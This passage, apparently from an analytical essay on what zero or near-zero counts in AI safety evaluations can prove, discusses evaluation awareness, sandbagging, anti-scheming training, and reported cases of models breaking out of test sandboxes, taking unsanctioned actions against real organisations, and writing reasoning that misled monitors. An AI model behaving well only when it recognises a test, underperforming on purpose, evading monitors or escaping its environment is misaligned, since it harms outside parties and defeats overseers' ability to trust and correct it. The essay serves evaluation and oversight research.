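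Evidence that pooling improves AI evaluations is still modest. *HSPR* (2026) uses it to estimate software agents' benchmark scores. Removing the hierarchy raised the average error from 1.66 to 1.81 percentage points, but the interval for the difference included zero. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools results across test settings to check whether stopping an evaluation early changes its conclusions. Both papers deal with overall results, which are much less sparse than counts of sabotage.

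The main danger is that pooling can hide an exceptional model. Suppose a third invented model, C, has 100 flags, five of them for sabotage, and the group's average sabotage share of 0.5% is given the weight of 1,000 flags. C's own share is ten times the average, and a model with an average share would produce five or more sabotage flags in only about one in 6,000 samples of 100. Yet the pooled estimate for C is 0.9%, less than twice the average. The method assumes that C is an ordinary member of the group, and the five flags are a reason to doubt that.

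Pooling across categories also assumes that their rates are similar. Two subcategories of overreach may well have similar rates, but there is little reason to expect sabotage to be about as common as deception. A team that pools should therefore report the raw counts beside the estimates and investigate any surprising count before averaging it with others.

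## Zero misbehaviour when the model recognises the test

More trials make a zero count more convincing only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real use. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 3% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, its developer will count zero deletions whether there are 1,000 runs or a million. The upper bound on the deletion rate will fall from 0.3% to 0.0003%, while the rate in real use stays at 3%.

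Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The resulting zero count resembles a structural zero because the behaviour cannot occur under test conditions, but those conditions end when the developer releases the model.

### The assumption that links test and deployment

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* contains a short proof that a clean test by itself places no limit on misbehaviour in deployment. Let $Q(x)$ be the share of test trials that present situation $x$, $P(x)$ the share in deployment, and $h(x)$ the chance that the model misbehaves there. A clean test bounds the average of $h$ over $Q$, but the rate of misbehaviour in deployment is the average over $P$. Suppose the model always misbehaves in a set of situations $A$ and never outside it. If $A$ is extremely rare in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment, the test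 will almost always come out clean even though the model misbehaves with nearly every user. With evaluation awareness, $A$ is the set of situations that the model does not recognise as tests.

A bound on real use therefore needs an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. One that would be enough is that no situation is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the test. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)h(x)=\sum_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)h(x)\le c\sum_x Q(x)h(x),$$

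and the upper bound on the real rate is about $3c/n$ instead of $3/n$.

Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on whether it thinks it is being tested, and it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. If it recognises 90% of actual tests, it takes 95% of real tasks but only 10% of tests to be real, so $c$ is 95/10 = 9.5. The table shows how quickly the bound weakens.

| Share of tests the model recognises | $c$ | Upper bound on the real rate after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.3% |
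|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.57% | 1,900 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 2.8% | 9,500 |
| 99% | 95 | 28% | 95,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no useful bound | no number is enough |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that recognition is independent across trials. Kaur considers a model that settles on one policy for the whole evaluation once it infers that it is under test. Every result then depends on that one choice, so further trials add little information. If a risky model has an 80% chance of recognising the evaluation at the start and behaving well throughout, it will pass at least 80% of the time, however long the test is. A clean result then cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of at most 1.25.

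### How well models recognise tests

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. At telling the two apart, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The clues that gave tests away included formatting and synthetic web pages.

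These scores may overstate how well models recognise an ordinary test, because the researchers asked them directly whether they were being tested, and the question itself was a clue. All the models also labelled too many real conversations as tests. A model that mistakes users for testers would carry some of its test behaviour into real use, which would narrow the gap between its behaviour in tests and in deployment.

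Models appear to be recognising tests more often. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models. The experimental models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test.

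### Anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research in which misbehaviour fell almost to zero while the models' awareness of being tested rose. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers counted covert actions as a proxy for scheming. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

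OpenAI trained versions of its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report any violation. To check that the training carried over to unfamiliar tasks, different researchers used different methods to build the test environments, more than 180 of them across 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained. A smaller test could easily have missed them. At o3's new rate, 100 independent trials would contain no covert actions 67% of the time.

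The researchers tested the effect of this awareness by editing the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they inserted it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. Models also showed more awareness after the anti-scheming training. OpenAI concludes that awareness could explain some of the fall in covert actions, and that the improvement might carry over less well to real use.

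Test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If o3 never acted covertly in tests it recognised and behaved as before in the others, the share of tests it failed to recognise would have had to drop to about 3% of its earlier level to account for the whole fall. Awareness quite plausibly explains part of it. In separate conversations that resembled real use, anti-scheming training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that the two results are not directly comparable, because it measured deception differently there, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

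### When a clean test raises suspicion

Training that removes scheming and training that teaches a model to hide it can produce the same test results. A clean test can even raise the probability that the model is hiding misbehaviour.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model misbehaves openly, a 45% chance that it is safe, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. An openly misbehaving model would pass the test 1% of the time, and the other two kinds would always pass. After a clean result, the probability of open misbehaviour drops to 1%. The probability that the model is safe rises to 89%, but the probability of hidden misbehaviour also rises, from 5% to 10%. The test makes open misbehaviour unlikely, but the odds of a safe model against a concealing one remain nine to one.

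METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on software tasks more often than any other publicly tested model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found the obviousness of the cheating reassuring because it suggested that people would notice more serious problems too. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

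### Suppressing awareness in Claude

Editing a model's written reasoning cannot remove test awareness that the model does not write down. Anthropic has tried to suppress this awareness in the model's internal state. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) covers the effects on behaviour in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations.

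*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic found the directions to suppress. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It also compared the model's state after contrasting statements, such as one that presents a scenario as fiction and one that presents it as real. It then weakened the signs of awareness with activation steering, the technique Angell and colleagues used to make models refuse less.

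Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the steering made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests much less often and in some cases made misaligned behaviour more common. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and were active while the model read a series of emails meant to trick it into blackmail. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test. Fortune (2025) quotes Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, as unable to rule out that test awareness partly drove the model's low deception rates.

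Neither outcome of a steering test is easy to interpret. If misbehaviour rises, the steering may have exposed hidden behaviour or damaged the model's judgement in general. Steering just as strongly in a random direction helps separate these explanations. If misbehaviour stays at zero, the model may be safe, or the steering may have stopped it from mentioning the test but not from recognising it.

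In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi argues that test awareness was not the main reason for the model's improvement. The model also improved on tests it had no way to recognise, because they gave it little context and could have occurred in exactly the same form in real use. This is a good argument for those tests, since a model that cannot tell a test from real use should behave the same way in both. It does not extend to elaborate scenarios about blackmail or sabotage, which a model will seldom meet in ordinary work. Zvi also accepts that awareness had some effect in many places.

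For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite that tempts models to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In the system card passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that Haiku often mentioned being in a test in all three scenarios. The suite used many similar versions of these scenarios, so Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognised the test in versions where it did not mention one.

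The results for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 successor, are more reassuring. Anthropic found that it mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did and that its internal state could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. A model can evidently recognise a test without behaving very differently, so a high rate of awareness is not enough reason to discard a zero count.

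### Zero mentions of a test

Testers often measure awareness by counting how many answers mention a test, but this count can also be misleadingly zero. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign that awareness is becoming harder to detect. The model behaved as if it recognised a test, but its written reasoning contained no trace of this. In count-data terms, searching that reasoning for mentions of a test would return a detection zero.

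*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys models with public weights on scenarios that invite agents to misbehave, and finds almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of them. It then looks for unstated awareness with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Anthropic also worries that its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

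Anthropic also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A count of zero successes, such as working cyberattacks, could then lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the model cannot carry them out. The model might underperform without a sinister motive, for example because it is reluctant to act dishonestly.

### Models that did worse in the test

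Awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how well six OpenAI models, acting as agents, respect warnings in a test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, compares test cases with real cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test.

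A model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. When its reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the purpose was resisting malicious instructions planted in its materials, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose and naming the wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

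The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI, which discussed the study in December 2026, associated the pattern with models that often engage in metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, outside the story that the task presents. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though it gave the wrong rates.

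This finding shows that developers cannot correct for awareness by always adjusting the rate upwards. It is less helpful for interpreting a zero count. A bias that adds failures cannot produce a false zero, so a zero count from a test biased in that direction is more reassuring than it looks. But the developer would have to know the direction of the bias, which seems to depend on how the model interprets each test. The purpose of a blackmail scenario is fairly obvious, so recognition is more likely to lower the count there than in a test whose purpose is easy to mistake.

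*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of ability than when it treated them as tests of safety. Suppressing both kinds of test awareness together could therefore raise or lower the number of harmful answers, depending on which kind was more common.

Hiding every sign of a test can itself produce a zero. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet. It did both when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. A test that concealed its grader would have recorded no misbehaviour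 on these requests. That zero would be accurate for ordinary conversations, but not for real tasks that come with a visible score.

### Realistic tests, steering and real use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the available remedies, including making tests resemble deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. Making tests more realistic can help far more than running more trials. In the earlier table, reducing the share of recognised tests from 99% to 50% strengthens the bound as much as running 50 times as many trials.

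Some of the changes are simple. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that prompted the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Replaying real conversations also helps. Williams and colleagues found that rates of awareness in replays were close to those in real use. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal that a replay is artificial, and that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

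A test that the model believes is real can also cover a different job from the one it will be deployed to do. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security system and takes the work to be real, but the developer later deploys it in a different cybersecurity role. Its clean record in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour in that role. Removing the model's awareness of being tested makes the test a fair sample of the conditions it imitates, but those conditions still have to match the conditions of use.

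Testers can use steering even in scenarios that would be hard to disguise. A zero count under steering is most informative when testers have shown that the steering works on a positive control. The models that Hua and colleagues trained to act differently in evaluations could serve as controls. Suppose steering exposed the hidden behaviour in 80% of such models and caused no false alarms in safe ones. A clean steered test would then cut the odds of hidden misbehaviour fivefold. This estimated reduction would be too large if the behaviour that researchers trained into the controls was easier to uncover than behaviour that arose by itself.

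Observing real use avoids the need to make a test look real, and it can reveal behaviour for which no test exists. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, which exposed new kinds of failure that the pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

A zero count from real use also has limits. OpenAI notes that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block an action hide what the model would have done without them. A developer who sees no deleted files in a million tasks may have a well-behaved model or a permission system that blocks deletions. The record bounds the deletion rate only with that system on, so it doesn't cover a customer who switches it off.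 The bound also depends on monitors noticing every deletion, and in 2026 several test records were found to have missed far more serious events.

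## Breaches in 2026 that test records had missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to start searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had found by the next day that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during six test runs, the earliest in April. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

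The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic (2026) later reported that it found the case in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

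| Incident | Date of event | Date found | Who found it | Records searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | Anthropic | 141,006 runs |
| Fourth breach in Anthropic's tests | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | about 481 million transcripts in the later scan |
| Unsanctioned actions in a UK government test | 25–28 July | 28 July | The testers' security team | 122 runs |

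Two other reported incidents came to light late. One occurred in a Google test in May, and Google confirmed it in September. In the other, an OpenAI agent accessed Australian Medicare files in June, which became known in August. A search found no count of the runs examined for either incident, so their rates can't be calculated.

Anthropic's six runs with break-ins, out of 141,006, are a rate of about 1 in 23,500. On 22 July, when the record showed no break-ins, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1 in 47,000 for the same runs. Two days later, the search found twice that rate. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the record showed no break-ins only because nobody had found them.

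The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Seven runs are now known to have involved break-ins. Out of 481 million transcripts, that is 1 in 69 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which a break-in was impossible. Including them makes break-ins look almost 3,000 times rarer than they were in the runs where they could have happened.

The runs were not independent either. Four of the six hit the same organisation in the same exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, which built the tests, also worked for OpenAI, which said in August that a similar misconfiguration had let its models reach the internet. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue. It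 argues that evaluators should be able to tell a customer, months later, whether its runs used a faulty set-up. Without records of the set-up, a developer cannot tell which of its earlier zero counts to distrust.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had few enough runs to review them all. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

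The rate is 8.2% of runs, with a two-sided 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. The true uncertainty is wider. The interval assumes independent runs, but one agent left instructions and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

The overall rate also depends on how many runs each model had. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, about nine each. Zero cases in nine runs gives an upper bound of 28% on a model's rate, so any one of those five could take unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5.

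These figures do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, a configuration that is not commercially available. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed the intended limits to succeed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

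Anthropic tried to recreate the incidents in simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. It also does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. Anthropic had never run a test like this before the incidents, so its earlier tests could not have revealed how Mythos 5 would behave under these conditions.

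In another simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of eight released models carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. This positive control shows that the simulation could bring out the behaviour. The error bar on the 38% matches 19 attacks in 50 runs. If each of the other models also had 50 runs, the upper bound on each one's attack rate is 5.8%. The control does not rule out that those models held back because they recognised a test.

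### When the monitor misses some events

Let $s$ be the sensitivity of a monitor, the share of real events that it flags. If there are no false alarms, a trial produces a flag with probability $ps$. The rule of three therefore limits $ps$ instead of $p$, which gives

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}.$$

After a million trials without a flag, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in a million if the monitor catches every event, 6 in a million if it catches half, and 300 in a million if it catches 1%. If it catches none, there is no upper bound.

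Developers rarely know $s$. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". Developers can estimate $s$ by running the monitor on known events. Anthropic did this for three of its incidents, testing a set of classifiers that look for cyberattacks, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

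| Share flagged or blocked | Mythos 5 incident | Opus 4.7 incident | Internal research model incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack classifiers | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns | over 40% of turns |
| Coding-tool classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions | about 50% of actions | incident caught, share not given |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying and concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed it. The model's written reasoning misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions. But removing the reasoning everywhere could cause other incidents to be missed, because the monitor would probably not have caught the internal model's incident if that model had not written about the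 harm it had caused.

Catching two incidents out of three gives an estimated sensitivity of 67%, with a two-sided 95% interval from 9% to 99%, so the bound after a million transcripts with no flags could be anywhere from 3 to 32 in a million. The sensitivity estimate is also likely to be too high, because it includes only incidents that somebody found and leaves out any that were harder to find.

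Simulated incidents give larger samples. OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The test events need to vary in kind. A monitor that always catches one kind of event and never catches another could score 50% on an even mixture of the two, but a zero count from it would not be evidence that the second kind was absent.

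### Reading transcripts that nobody flagged

A developer can also check a monitor by reading some of the transcripts it passed. Suppose a monitor flags none of a million transcripts, and reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the transcripts, or about 1,000, could still contain the behaviour.

This figure requires no assumption about the monitor, but it does require that the reviewers notice every event in the transcripts they read. If they catch only half, up to 2,000 events may remain. Reviewers who missed nothing would have to read about 260,000 transcripts to lower the limit from 1,000 to 10.

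If there were 1,000 events and the monitor flagged none, its sensitivity would almost certainly be below 0.3%. The random review is therefore useful mainly for detecting a monitor that misses nearly every instance of a fairly common behaviour. If the developer had good evidence that the monitor caught half of all events, the lack of flags alone would limit the expected number of events to about six, and the 3,000 readings would add very little.

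Reading a random sample becomes less practical as the number of records grows. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan did not escalate about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing, up to about 470,000 events could remain. They would have to read 1.4 million transcripts to lower that upper limit to 1,000.

As with flagged answers, reviewers can do better by reading mainly the transcripts most likely to contain a breach, such as those from long runs with internet access, along with a random sample of the rest.

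### More false alarms than events

A monitor can also flag harmless transcripts. If it does so at a rate $f$, the share of its flags that are real events is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a million transcripts contain ten real events, and the monitor catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. It will flag nine real events and about 1,000 harmless transcripts, so fewer than 1% of the flags will be real. A developer who reported every flag as an event would overstate the rate about a hundredfold.

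Subtracting the expected number of false alarms seems an obvious remedy, but it rarely works for rare behaviours. If $g$ is the share of transcripts flagged, the corrected rate is

$$p = \frac{g-f}{s-f}.$$

With 1,009 flags in a million and the correct value of $f$, 0.1%, this gives ten events. If the developer thinks $f$ is 0.09%, it gives 121, and if the developer thinks $f$ is 0.11%, it gives about minus 101. To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 this way, the developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within much less than 1 in 100,000.

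The usual solution is to examine each flag more carefully. The first stage of Anthropic's scan escalated 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9% of the total, and these included just seven runs with known break-ins. If the second stage had wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the escalated transcripts, reviewers would have had about 920 false reports to check by hand. But each stage can also discard real events. If each stage catches 80% of the events that reach it, the two together catch only 64%.

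A developer may also switch a monitor off because it raises too many false alarms. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers did well on all three incidents, but the company does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. The model's task in such a test is to attack something, so the classifiers flag the instructions before the model has done anything wrong. They are highly sensitive to unauthorised attacks but cannot distinguish them from authorised ones.

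### Estimates from two detectors

If two detectors search the same records, the overlap between their findings can show how much both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 events, human reviewers find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The reviewers found half of the monitor's events. If the two work independently, the reviewers should also have found half of all the events, so the total is about 60. In general, if the detectors find $a$ and $b$ events and have $m$ in common, the estimated total is

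$$\hat{N}=\frac{ab}{m}.$$

The two lists contain 50 different events, so about ten are still missing.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an event that is hard for one detector to catch is often hard for the other. Suppose there are 200 events, and each detector has an 80% chance of catching any of the 100 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching any of the 100 hard ones. On average, each finds 90 events, and they have 65 in common. Together they find 115 different events and miss 85, but the estimate is about 125 events in total, which implies that they missed only ten. Events that neither detector can catch do not affect the estimate, however many there are.

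Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its second found those three and one more. Both searches looked for signs of internet access, so both could have missed an incident that left none. Anthropic also already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search. The formula doesn't account for either problem, and its estimate of $3\times4/3=4$ incidents in total suggests that none are missing.

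Two monitors that both read a model's reasoning probably miss more of the same incidents than a monitor and a record of network traffic do. AISI discovered its incident through unusual traffic, before anyone had reviewed the transcripts. But very different detectors can cause the opposite error. If each is best at catching what the other misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate will be too high.

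The method needs at least one event that both detectors found. If both find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A developer with a zero count can use two detectors to search more thoroughly, but cannot use their overlap to estimate how many events remain undetected.

### Testing only the final model

Some of the models behind these incidents were never released. The models in Anthropic's four incidents included an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that two episodes OpenAI disclosed in July, including the Hugging Face attack, also involved internal models that the public never had. Tests of the finished product cannot show what an earlier version did during development.

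This strengthens Apollo Research's case for giving outside evaluators more access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internals, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. It also wants them to review training runs. Evaluators could inspect confidential material and publish only their conclusions. By working with several developers, they could also become expert at detecting scheming, which individual developers have little commercial reason to do.

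Apollo would benefit if developers accepted this argument, since its business is evaluating models. It says the arrangement works only if such reviews become normal practice, which would increase demand for them. It also concedes that developers have much more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, builds on the same point, saying that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. The Forum has an interest too, since outside review would require its members to open their records. Its position still allows for a good deal of outside review, and it accepts that outsiders can bring independence and find problems that insiders miss.

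The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in its regular pre-release tests, and two of the four models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, reached customers. Anthropic could have caught those cases by reading its transcripts, without anyone reviewing the training. The later simulations show that a test with the right scenario can expose the behaviour in the finished Mythos 5. On the other hand, Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator.

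Testing throughout development would close some of the gap. Older guidance from AISI recommends tests whenever a model in training exceeds the best existing models on general benchmarks, and again after major changes such as new tools. But a model can misbehave between tests, so developers also need to monitor its everyday internal use.

OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations assess its work from the inside. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there. The claims they will assess include a zero count, that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a claim about sensitivity, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The first claim is worth little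 unless the second is true.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Commercial ties are also a concern. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access or income has less reason to keep searching after finding nothing.

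## How developers report that nothing was found

Developers publish many of their zero counts in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Outsiders seldom see the transcripts behind a card, so they can judge a zero count only if the developer explains how it arose. Readers can infer much more from some of OpenAI's statements from late 2026 than from others.

### Hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

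OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought (CoT), mostly in tests where the researchers had told it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds, "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning", meaning reasoning concealed in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI takes this lack of evidence as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument seems to be that on a harder task, the model would have to write its reasoning down, and a monitor could then read it unless the model had disguised it.

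The overview gives no number of trials for this statement, so no upper bound can be computed from it. Even with a number, the search might miss cases, because hidden reasoning is supposed to look like ordinary text. If OpenAI had searched 10,000 independent transcripts with a method that detects 1% of cases, finding nothing would still be consistent with hidden reasoning in up to 3% of them. OpenAI could estimate the method's sensitivity by training a model to hide its reasoning and recording how often the method detects it.

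The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* disputes several of OpenAI's inferences about Astra, including what it calls claims about the model's "inability to do steganography". OpenAI's wording in the overview is more careful. It reports only a lack of evidence, says the risk "may" be limited, and explains that its findings on evasion come largely from adversarial tests. But OpenAI does use the lack of evidence to play down a risk its other tests had revealed. A zero count is weak support for doing so when the number of trials and the sensitivity of the test are unknown.

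### A rate of 99.93%

A near-zero result for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, is more informative. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in the ExploitGym Honeypot test, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The test appears to give a model a chance to do something forbidden while it works on a difficult hacking problem.

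Business Today gives no trial count, but the percentage implies a minimum. If it is a simple share of runs, the failure rate rounds to 0.07%, which requires at least 1,334 runs, because even one failure in fewer runs would round to a higher rate. One failure in 1,334 independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of 0.36% on the failure rate, and any larger test that fits the percentage gives a smaller upper bound.

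A score of 100% does not imply any minimum number of trials. A model that stayed within bounds in ten runs out of ten would score 100%, but the upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. The number of trials is therefore most important when there were no failures.

The result for GPT-5.6 Cyber also helps, because it shows that the test can detect the behaviour. If the new model had failed as often as the old one, 1,334 runs would have produced about 74 failures. OpenAI ran the test without the safety prompts it uses in deployment, so the model may do better with real customers. But the model may have recognised the honeypot as a test. A failure rate of 0.07% would still mean about 700 failures in a million similar opportunities.

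### "Similar" results for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, and that the models had become easier to jailbreak, which led OpenAI to adjust what they refuse.

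OpenAI deserves credit for reporting these setbacks at the top of the card. But the word "similarly" calls for as much caution as a zero count, because two models can get identical scores when both fail too rarely for the test to detect. If one model fails in 0.2% of trials and another in 0.002%, there is about a 36% chance that neither would fail in 500 trials each, even though the first model's failure rate is a hundred times the second's. Zvi goes further and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since evaluations become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible given the rise in evaluation awareness, but we can't confirm it from the scores alone.

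The biology results in the same card show how much a finding of "no change" depends on the test. By Zvi's account, OpenAI's own tests found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Another outside evaluator, SecureBio, found improvements on some measures and declines on others. Zvi's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. Another possible explanation is that the evaluators measured different skills.

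### Nine earlier documents

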